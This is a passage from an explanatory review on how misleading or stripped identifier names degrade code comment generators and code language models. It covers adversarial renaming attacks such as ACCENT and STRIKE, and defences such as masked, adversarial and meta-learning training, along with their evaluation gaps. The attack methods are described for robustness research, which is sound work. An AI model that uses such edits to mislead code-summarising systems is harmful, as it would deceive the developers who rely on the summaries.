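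where $n$ is the number of questions and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of question $i$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

The four reasoning-tuned models had correlations with the students between 0.30 and 0.47. The other three had correlations between 0.02 and 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The reasoning-tuned models agreed with beginners about as well as with the most experienced students.

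The correlation of 0.47 is moderate, but it could not have been much higher because the students' scores are imprecise. The 600 answers were spread over 100 questions (20 functions, each in five versions), which leaves only six answers per question.

Agreement with people isn't a sign of skill, since the model with the highest correlation, Phi-4 Mini, got at most 6% of the answers right on any version. Its few correct answers tended to be on questions that students also found easier. One plausible reason is that people and models that work through a program step by step have more chances to make mistakes when there are more steps. The correlation could then come mostly from the length of the calculations and little from the names.

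Brain recordings provide another way to compare difficulty. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) used existing recordings of programmers reading short pieces of code. Some of the pieces contained a pattern known to confuse people, such as `R = 3 + V1++`, which uses the value of `V1` and increases it in the same statement. The clearer version does this in two statements.

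Abdelsalam and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to measure how improbable each token was. The improbable tokens tended to be where the recordings showed signs of confusion, and higher improbability tended to accompany stronger signs of confusion. Qwen2.5-Coder is a coding model, and models of that type showed almost no agreement with the students, so whether a model resembles people depends partly on what researchers measure. A token can be improbable without being misunderstood, and this study did not involve misleading names.

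### Comparing confidence

A wrong answer does more harm when it comes with confidence. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it had assigned to the tokens of its own answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the same model's other answers under the same conditions, so a high $z$ means the model was more confident than usual. The researchers counted an answer as confidently wrong if it was incorrect and $z$ was at least 1.

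The study has response times for the students but no confidence figure, so it can't show whether students or models were more often confidently wrong. The models' confidence results also come from a separate set of 50 functions that the students never saw.

On those functions, misleading names had no consistent effect on confidence. Compared with uninformative names, they made the models more confident in their wrong answers on 24 functions and less confident on 26. Confidently wrong answers were most common when the false names were furthest in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on names. They made up 10% of answers in that case (8 of 80) and 5% when neither condition held (10 of 202), which is weak evidence of a difference.

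Token probabilities are also a poor guide to how confident a summary will sound. A model can assign a low probability to each word of a sentence that expresses no doubt, and the reader doesn't see those probabilities.

### Professionals explaining real methods

An older experiment used a task closer to comment generation than predicting an output is. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain the purpose of six Java methods from widely used libraries. The developers never saw the methods' names. One group saw the original variable names from the start. The other first saw single letters (`a`, `b`, `c`) and received the real names in two stages, with up to ten minutes for each.

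These are the times that developers needed, in minutes:

| Method | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 (2 of 4 wrong) | 8–12 (all correct) |

The difference is statistically significant for the first three methods, despite the tiny groups. The letters probably slowed developers down even more than the table shows, because some found the answer only after receiving real names. With `reverse`, everyone in the letters group missed that the range stops just before its end index, although a `- 1` in the code shows it. They noticed when they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`, so a good name can direct readers to a detail they missed in the code.

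The original names in `replaceChars` were misleading. The method exchanges each character in its `searchChars` parameter for the corresponding character in its `replaceChars` parameter. Given the text "hello", with "hl" and "jp", it returns "jeppo". Three of the four developers who saw the original names thought at first that it replaced one piece of text with another, which would leave "hello" unchanged because it doesn't contain "hl". Only one of them corrected himself after reading further.

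In the sixth method, `abbreviateMiddle`, an integer variable had a name that suggested text. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another answered incorrectly, while everyone who started with letters in place of the names answered correctly.

Avidan and Feitelson conclude that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. Their design supports a slightly different claim, because the developers who began with letters later saw the real names too. For `replaceChars`, the first set of names these developers received was always enough to understand the method. They may have done better because they had studied the code before any name could suggest an answer. Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen the methods for their names and did not realise how poor some of the names were until the experiment began.

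The developers rated parameter names as more useful than local variable names in 79% of cases. Du and colleagues' attacks on comment generators also worked best on the method name and parameters, so people and models seem to rely on much the same names to infer a method's purpose.

### What a good name is worth

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, in which 72 professional C# developers looked for errors in short functions that used whole words, abbreviations or single letters as names. The developers found 19% more logic errors per minute when the names were words. The type of name made no significant difference for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can find without understanding the function.

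Comments at the top of each function explained what every letter or abbreviation stood for. The developers therefore had the same information in all three versions, and they lost speed because they had to look up or remember the meanings. Code stripped of its names usually has no such comments, so its readers are worse off than these developers were.

Names suggested by software don't necessarily bring the same benefit. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people four functions that a decompiler had reconstructed from compiled programs. Each function appeared either with the decompiler's default names or with names and types suggested by a machine-learning tool. Participants did not perform significantly better on questions about the code when they had the suggestions, but they preferred the versions that included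 them.

### When a summary repeats the reader's mistake

Shen and colleagues argue that nobody should expect people or models to ignore names. The human experiments support this, because professionals constantly use the information in names and miss it when it is gone. It is therefore excusable for a summary to omit a purpose that only the names conveyed, as GPT-4o's summary of the renamed Minesweeper program did, but not to misdescribe behaviour that the code shows. Claude Opus 4.6 often described a force correctly despite its false name.

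Programmers can also say when they are unsure. When developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study had to explain `repeat` without its names, some began with "my guess is" or put their confidence at 60% or 80%. None of the false summaries quoted in earlier sections contains such a warning.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen recommend choosing models that make mistakes on the same code that people find difficult, since their failures should be easier to inspect and supervise. There is a strong argument against doing this for summaries, because people mostly ask for a summary when code is hard to read, and such a model is least reliable on that code. If the same names mislead both the model and the reader, the summary will confirm the reader's mistake. A developer who already believes that `replaceChars` swaps one piece of text for another has even less reason to check the code after reading the same claim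 in a summary.

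## Training comment generators to depend less on names

A user who suspects that a program's names are misleading can only change the prompt, and the experiments on prompts suggest that this helps little. The developer of a comment generator can also train the model on code with missing or misleading names. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes training on altered code as the main defence against behaviour-preserving edits, but warns that it can make a model worse on ordinary code or leave it open to new attacks.

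### Hiding names at random

Zhou and colleagues published a defence together with ACCENT, which they call masked training. For each function, software picks a few identifiers at random and replaces them with a blank marker. The model then has to produce the human comment twice, once from the original function and once from the masked copy. Its error on a program $p$ with a comment $c$ of $m$ words is

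$$L(p,c) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(c_t \mid c_{<t},\,p)$$

The error is small when the model gives each word of the human comment a high probability, based on the code and the words before it. If $p'$ is the masked copy, training looks for the parameters

$$\theta^{*} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\{\lambda\, L(p,c) + (1-\lambda)\, L(p',c)\}$$

The first term keeps the model good at ordinary code. The second penalises it for depending on the hidden names. If the marker replaces `getName`, for example, the model can no longer copy "gets the name" from the method's name and has to use what is left of the function. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training.

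Masked training requires only a second pass through each function, with no attack. Data augmentation, the usual alternative, runs an attack on programs from the training set, adds the altered programs to the set with their original comments, and trains the model again.

Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on the five comment generators that they had attacked. Besides the Transformer, CSCG and Rencos, these include an LSTM, an older network that reads code one token after another, and a GNN, or graph neural network, which also reads the syntax tree. These are the BLEU scores on Java, first on clean (unedited) code and then after ACCENT changed two names:

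| Model | Normal, clean | Normal, attacked | Augmented, clean | Augmented, attacked | Masked, clean | Masked, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 | 13.08 | 38.14 | 22.62 | 39.60 | 31.88 |
| Transformer | 44.58 | 13.23 | 34.14 | 18.10 | 44.84 | 40.10 |
| GNN | 39.41 | 16.44 | 34.28 | 17.32 | 36.55 | 19.56 |
| CSCG | 42.39 | 8.85 | 35.37 | 15.93 | 35.39 | 18.37 |
| Rencos | 44.00 | 40.68 | 41.47 | 40.33 | 43.73 | 43.51 |

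Masked training restored about 86% of the score the Transformer had lost under attack, without lowering its score on clean code. The GNN gained only three points under attack and lost almost as many on clean code. CSCG's score under attack doubled but stayed very low, and its score on clean code fell by seven points. The gains were smaller on Python, where the Transformer's score under attack rose from 18.87 to 28.65 and data augmentation worked better than masking for CSCG.

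The Transformer did this well with two names changed even though functions in this Java dataset contain only 3.2 identifiers on average. ACCENT picks replacements close to the originals, so `rawOutput` still contains the word "output", and calls to outside libraries keep their names. A model trained on code with gaps can use these remaining clues. Given the version of the `bytes` method that had produced "get explicitly number of bytes from byte array", the masked model wrote "get response as byte array", which was identical to the programmer's comment.

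The table probably makes data augmentation look worse than it is. There, augmentation lowered the Transformer's score on clean code by ten points. *Training Deep Code Comment Generation Models via Data Augmentation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), by four of the six researchers who developed masked training, reports a test on the same Java dataset, starting from a Transformer with the same clean score. The researchers altered 9,957 of the 69,708 training functions with Metropolis-Hastings renaming and added the results to the training set. The clean score rose slightly, from 44.58 to 45.41, and the score under the Metropolis-Hastings attack rose from 14.97 to 26.77. The table used a different attack, so its score of 18.10 isn't directly comparable with 26.77, but augmentation evidently doesn't have to lower the clean score by ten points. On Python, augmentation cut Rencos's clean score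 from 33.34 to 15.58, which looks more like a training run that went wrong than a typical result.

### What six students thought of the comments

Zhou and colleagues also asked six graduate students of software engineering to rate the comments. All had at least three years' experience with both Java and Python. The sample contained 200 functions, 20 in each language for each of the five generators, and three students rated the comments on each function. They saw the code, the reference comment and three generated comments, with nothing to show which training method lay behind each one. The scale ran from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good):

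| Training | Similarity to reference, Java | Naturalness, Java | Informativeness, Java | Similarity to reference, Python | Naturalness, Python | Informativeness, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.32 | 3.17 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 3.67 | 2.28 |
| Augmented | 2.88 | 4.23 | 2.48 | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.21 |
| Masked | 3.84 | 4.52 | 3.35 | 3.76 | 4.46 | 3.55 |

Masked training ranked first on every measure, so its advantage isn't just an artifact of BLEU. Its comments were still rated only between "neutral" and "good" for informativeness, or how much of the code's content they convey.

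The Python ratings for augmentation are a little worrying. Its comments were rated much more fluent but slightly less informative than those from normal training, so readers would have less reason to doubt them even though they wouldn't learn more from them.

None of the three questions was about whether a comment was true. Zhou and colleagues don't state whether the students rated comments on original or altered code, but the low marks for normal training suggest the code was altered.

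### Training against the most harmful edit

Random blanks are easy to produce, but they are not what an attacker would choose. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead trained their models, which predict a method's name from its body, against the $k$-adversary described earlier, an attacker who makes $k$ edits in a row:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{q\in Q^k} L(w,\,q(x),\,y)\right]$$

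The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most harmful sequence of edits, as before. Training adjusts the model's parameters $w$ to reduce the resulting error, averaged over the programs $x$ and correct names $y$ in the dataset $D$. It alternates between searching for edits and updating the parameters, because each update may change which edits are most harmful.

The inner search takes a lot of computation. With five edits there are too many sequences to try even once, and training would have to repeat the search on every program at every step. Edits also operate on the syntax tree, while the model takes a different format as input, so the software would have to convert each program back and forth.

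Ramakrishnan and colleagues made it affordable with several shortcuts:

- They trained only against single edits ($k = 1$), which leaves eight candidates per program.
- They applied the edits before training began and left the blanks open, so that during training the attacker only had to choose words.
- They chose new words once in each pass through the data for seq2seq, and once in every two passes for code2seq.
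- They picked the edit that did most harm to a whole batch of programs, not to each program separately.

They also trained on ordinary code, minimising $\lambda L + (1-\lambda)L_{adv}$ with $\lambda = 0.4$, where $L$ is the error on ordinary code and $L_{adv}$ is the error on the attacked code. This has the same form as the objective of masked training, but with a deliberately harmful edit in place of random blanks.

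A model trained against one edit might be helpless against five. These F1 scores come from the Java dataset in the earlier table of attacks on the two models:

| Model and training | No attack | One edit, chosen word | Five edits, chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, normal | 37.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| seq2seq, adversarial | 40.7 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| code2seq, normal | 41.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| code2seq, adversarial | 43.6 | 31.6 | 27.3 |

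The protection partly carried over to five edits, with seq2seq losing 14.4 points instead of 26.3. The best result was on another Java dataset, where adversarial training raised seq2seq's score under five edits from 9.8 to 29.7. The weakest result was for code2seq on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, where the score rose from 15.6 to 20.6 and the model still lost almost half its score to the attack.

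Two simpler kinds of training help to show which part of the method does the work. The table gives the average gain in F1 over the four datasets, under an attack with one edit and a chosen word:

| Training | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Add a randomly edited copy of each program | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| Most harmful edit, random words | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Most harmful edit, chosen words | 13.9 | 5.9 |

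Just adding edited code to the training data helped seq2seq only a little and didn't help code2seq. The choice of edit mattered a lot for both models, and the choice of words used in the edit also mattered a lot for code2seq.

### RoFTCodeSum and its staged datasets

RoFTCodeSum, by Zeng and colleagues, applies the idea to small language models that write full comments. It starts with Python functions from CodeSearchNet and makes two altered copies of each, in order of difficulty. In the first copy, a meaningless name replaces the function's own name. In the second, the parameters and variables lose their names as well. The function `smallest` would end up like this:

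```python
def func_1(var_1):
    var_2 = var_1[0]
    for var_3 in var_1:
        if var_3 < var_2:
            var_2 = var_3
    return var_2
```

A separate series has five added lines of dead code at the second level and ten at the third. The human-written comment stays the same at every level.

Each training step uses three batches, one from each level: $D^O$ (original), $D'$ (lightly altered) and $D''$ (heavily altered). The model first takes an ordinary step on the original code:

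$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta \mid D^O)$$

For each altered batch, the software then makes a temporary copy of the model, $\theta^l$, and splits the batch in half. The copy practises on the first half, called the support set:

$$\theta^{l} \leftarrow \theta^{l} - \beta\,\nabla_{\theta^{l}} L(\theta^{l} \mid D^{support})$$

The other half, the query set, serves as a test of the copy after its practice. The errors from both tests, added together, determine a second step for the real model:

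$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{D',\,D''} L(\theta^{l} \mid D^{query})$$

The step sizes $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all 0.00005. The method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model so that a little practice on a new task helps it a lot. It doesn't fit comment writing perfectly, because a deployed comment generator gets no practice before it answers. The method therefore relies on the benefit carrying over to a model that hasn't practised.

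These are the SBERT similarities, multiplied by 100, for DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Training | Original | No function name | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 56.56 | 42.44 | 23.13 |
| Original code only | 61.18 | 53.54 | 37.70 |
| All three levels, mixed | 61.34 | 55.88 | 51.48 |
| All three levels, easiest first | 60.97 | 55.59 | 51.08 |
| RoFTCodeSum | 61.87 | 56.95 | 53.12 |

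With all names replaced, RoFTCodeSum scored 15.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing the altered code into the training data alone gained 13.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters, RoFTCodeSum gained 6.6 points and mixing alone gained 5.5. Ordering the levels by difficulty did not help by itself.

The meta-learning step may still help, since RoFTCodeSum beat the mixture in every column for both models. But RoFTCodeSum updates the model twice per step and uses a different learning-rate schedule, and either difference could raise scores by a point or so. The significance tests in the results tables compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, not with the mixture.

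The results for dead code were different, mainly because dead code did little harm to begin with. Adding ten lines of it lowered the ordinarily trained DeepSeek-Coder's score by about two points. The mixture raised the model's score on that code by 0.8 points, and RoFTCodeSum raised it by 1.6.

In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a function called `shared` turns a number into an array and passes it to `theano.shared`, from a library for numerical computing. After an edit replaced all the programmer's names with placeholders such as `func_1`, the ordinarily trained model wrote "Function 1". RoFTCodeSum wrote "Create a shared variable from a numpy array", which is close to right. But the edit had left library names alone, so `shared` and `np.array` were still in the code, and RoFTCodeSum relied partly on those names instead.

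### Old examples and fresh attacks

An adversarial example is specific to the model that the attacker used to find it, so retraining the model may stop old examples from working even if new ones are just as easy to find. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) describes this in image recognition. Retraining stopped 90% of the researchers' existing examples, but they could generate new ones without much difficulty.

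For this reason *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for an adaptive attack, meaning one that somebody builds after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), almost no evaluations of defences included such attacks in 2017, and by 2020 nearly all did. Research on code has been slower to adopt the practice:

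| Study | Altered code in the test | Kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, masked training | Probably old examples | Blanks in training, substitute names in the test |
| Zhang and colleagues, augmentation | Old examples | Same attack in both |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Fresh attack on each model | Same eight edits in both |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fixed edits, no search | Same edits in both |
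| Duan and colleagues, fine-tuning | Old examples | Partly different |

The first row includes "probably" because Zhou and colleagues say that ACCENT generated the examples but don't say which version of the model it searched with. In their printed examples, the normal and masked models receive identical altered code, which suggests that they used old examples.

In their results, the undefended Transformer scored 13.23 on examples that ACCENT had made for it, but between 19.06 and 24.12 on examples made for the other four generators. This suggests that testing a model on examples made for a different one can raise its score by roughly six to eleven points, even without a defence. The masked Transformer scored 40.10, far above 24.12, so masking must account for most of the improvement. It is unknown how far that score would fall if ACCENT searched for new examples using the masked model.

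Ramakrishnan and colleagues have the best evidence here because their attacker calculated new words for each retrained model. The attacker is still fairly weak, since it finds each word in a single step and tries only ten sequences of edits.

Old examples are an even bigger problem in the test by Duan and colleagues, who fine-tuned three models on examples from one attack and tested them on stored examples from other attacks. They kept only examples that had already succeeded, which for comment generation means that the generated comment had a BLEU score of zero. Any change to a model is likely to raise a score of zero somewhat. They report no results for a model retrained without altered code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the defence.

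### Edits that training did not include

A developer can't train a comment generator on every possible edit in advance. The survey's warning about new attacks applies to all of these methods, and the tests provide little evidence of how well the methods would handle such attacks.

Zeng and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of placeholder. A model can learn from this to ignore a name like `var_1`, but not how to handle a false name, such as `attraction` for a force that repels, because nothing marks it as false. This gap is serious because false names did more damage than placeholders in the experiments of Shen and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues also did not report how the model trained on missing names performed on dead code, or how the model trained on dead code performed on missing names. They did not test code with flattened control flow, which the students in the previous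 section also had to read. They expect that their model might handle such code better than an ordinary one, but that flattening would still affect it somewhat unless the training data included examples.

Duan and colleagues tested models trained on one attack against another. Their own attack, STRIKE, changes structure as well as names, while ALERT changes only names. On the yes-or-no task of detecting security flaws, models fine-tuned on STRIKE's examples classified 68.6% of STRIKE's test examples correctly. Models fine-tuned on ALERT's examples classified 50.8% of them correctly, roughly the same as random guessing, so training on name changes had not prepared them for changes in structure.

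For comments, the source of the training examples made less difference. On ALERT's examples, the average BLEU score was 12.9 after fine-tuning on ALERT's own examples and 13.6 after fine-tuning on those from either BeamAttack or STRIKE, well below the scores of 19 to 20 on clean code. Duan and colleagues conclude that models that generate text are harder to protect than models that choose a label.

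### The comment that stays the same

All these methods pair altered code with the original comment or name. This is reasonable when the rest of the code still supports the comment, but less so for the velocity function, which contains only a division once its names are gone. A model trained to produce "returns the average velocity" from `var_1 / var_2` can reduce its error only by learning which comments most often go with a division. The training therefore rewards the model for guessing the intent correctly, but not for leaving it out.

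Something like this may have happened with another of Zhou and colleagues' examples. A Java method deletes an instance of a class, and removes the class from a list if no instances remain. After ACCENT renamed `deleteInstance` to `deleteInstances` and `idx` to `idx2`, the normal model wrote "is the class a specific method". The masked model correctly wrote that the class is removed if this is "the last such instance". But in the code shown, a marker replaces every number, so the model's input didn't include the number that the method compares the instance count with. On the unedited code, the normal model had written "first" instead of "last".

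Training a model to ignore edits that keep a program's behaviour could also make it ignore edits that change it, an error Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers. A simple check would be to run the mutations from the previous tests, such as `heap[0]` changed to `heap[-1]`, through a model before and after masked training. None of these studies did so or counted how many of the retrained models' comments were false.

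### The price on clean code

Names are usually accurate, so one would expect a model that relies on them less to do worse on ordinary code. Some early evidence fits. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), adversarial training cost code2vec about 5% of its F1 score on clean code. Later results disagree, even about the direction of the effect:

| Method and model | Measure | Clean, normal training | Clean, robust training |
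|---|---|---|---|
| Masked training, Transformer, Java | BLEU | 44.58 | 44.84 |
| Masked training, CSCG, Java | BLEU | 42.39 | 35.39 |
| Adversarial training, seq2seq, Java (CodeSearchNet) | F1 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| Adversarial training, code2seq, Python (CodeSearchNet) | F1 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| RoFTCodeSum, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, Python | SBERT | 61.18 | 61.87 |

Masked training raised the BLEU score on unedited programs in three of ten combinations of model and language (Zhou and colleagues count four) and lowered it in the rest, usually by less than two points. Adversarial training raised these scores in seven of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' eight cases, although they describe lower accuracy on such programs as the method's known drawback. Zeng and colleagues say their improvement challenges the idea of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unedited programs.

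In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) repeated adversarial training of this type. Over five runs, the average clean F1 score fell slightly, from 33.33 to 33.03 on Python and from 38.42 to 37.81 on Java, while scores under attack rose by five to six points.

The timing of the attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Jia and colleagues used a version of standard adversarial training that attacked the model at every batch. They then tried a staggered schedule, in which the model first goes through all the ordinary code and then trains on a round of attacked code. Both schedules followed the same pre-training, which taught the model to give a program and its edited copies similar vectors. On Python, attacks at every batch led to a clean score of 32.97 and an attacked score of 32.65, while the staggered schedule led to 42.12 and 40.70. Clean accuracy therefore depended far more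 on the training schedule than on whether the model saw attacked code at all.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose new words only once per pass to save computing time. This shortcut resembles the staggered schedule and may have accidentally kept their scores on unedited code from falling. They also cut each training set to 150,000 functions, and edited copies are an easy way to add variety to limited data.

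The type of edit probably matters as well. A placeholder such as `var_1` doesn't look like a name a programmer would choose, so a model can learn to rely on names in ordinary code and on other information when the names are placeholders, without losing accuracy. A plausible false name is harder to tell from a true one, so a model that learns to rely less on names because some are false will also rely less on the true ones. This difference would help to explain why Zeng and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, but it can't explain CSCG's loss of seven points, which came from training with blanks.

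### Do the results carry over to large models?

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest model the researchers retrained has seven billion parameters, and most have far fewer.

Retraining can bring a small model close to a large one. On CodeSearchNet code with all names replaced, RoFTCodeSum's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 53.12 on SBERT similarity. The five large models that Zeng and colleagues tested without retraining, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 52.96 on Python functions from the same collection with their identifiers replaced. Part of the small model's score comes from style, because fine-tuning on CodeSearchNet trains a model to write comments the way its programmers do, which raises SBERT similarity.

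Larger models may gain less from this training. With ordinary training, DeepSeek-Coder lost 23.5 points when tested without any of the original names, and RoFTCodeSum recovered 15.4 of them. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 14.3 and recovered 6.6. In a related task, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned models of one to seven billion parameters to write programs from English instructions containing typing errors, synonyms and changes of tense. The models that had handled such instructions worst improved most. Compared with fine-tuning on clean instructions, this training usually reduced the relative degradation by 4 to 6 percentage points, but it also usually reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 1 to 3. If the same holds for comments, a model such as GPT-5, which lost only a few points when Tang and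 colleagues renamed everything, would gain little from this training and might still do worse on ordinary code.

Size alone doesn't remove the problem, at least up to seven billion parameters. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, the fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model lost 15.2% with random names. A counterpart that also received a graph of the program's structure and data flow lost 0.3%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of it lost 1.6%. A language model did the scoring, and the test again left the names of library functions in place. Still, the result suggests that giving a model more information about the code's logic, instead of hiding the names, can also reduce its dependence on them.
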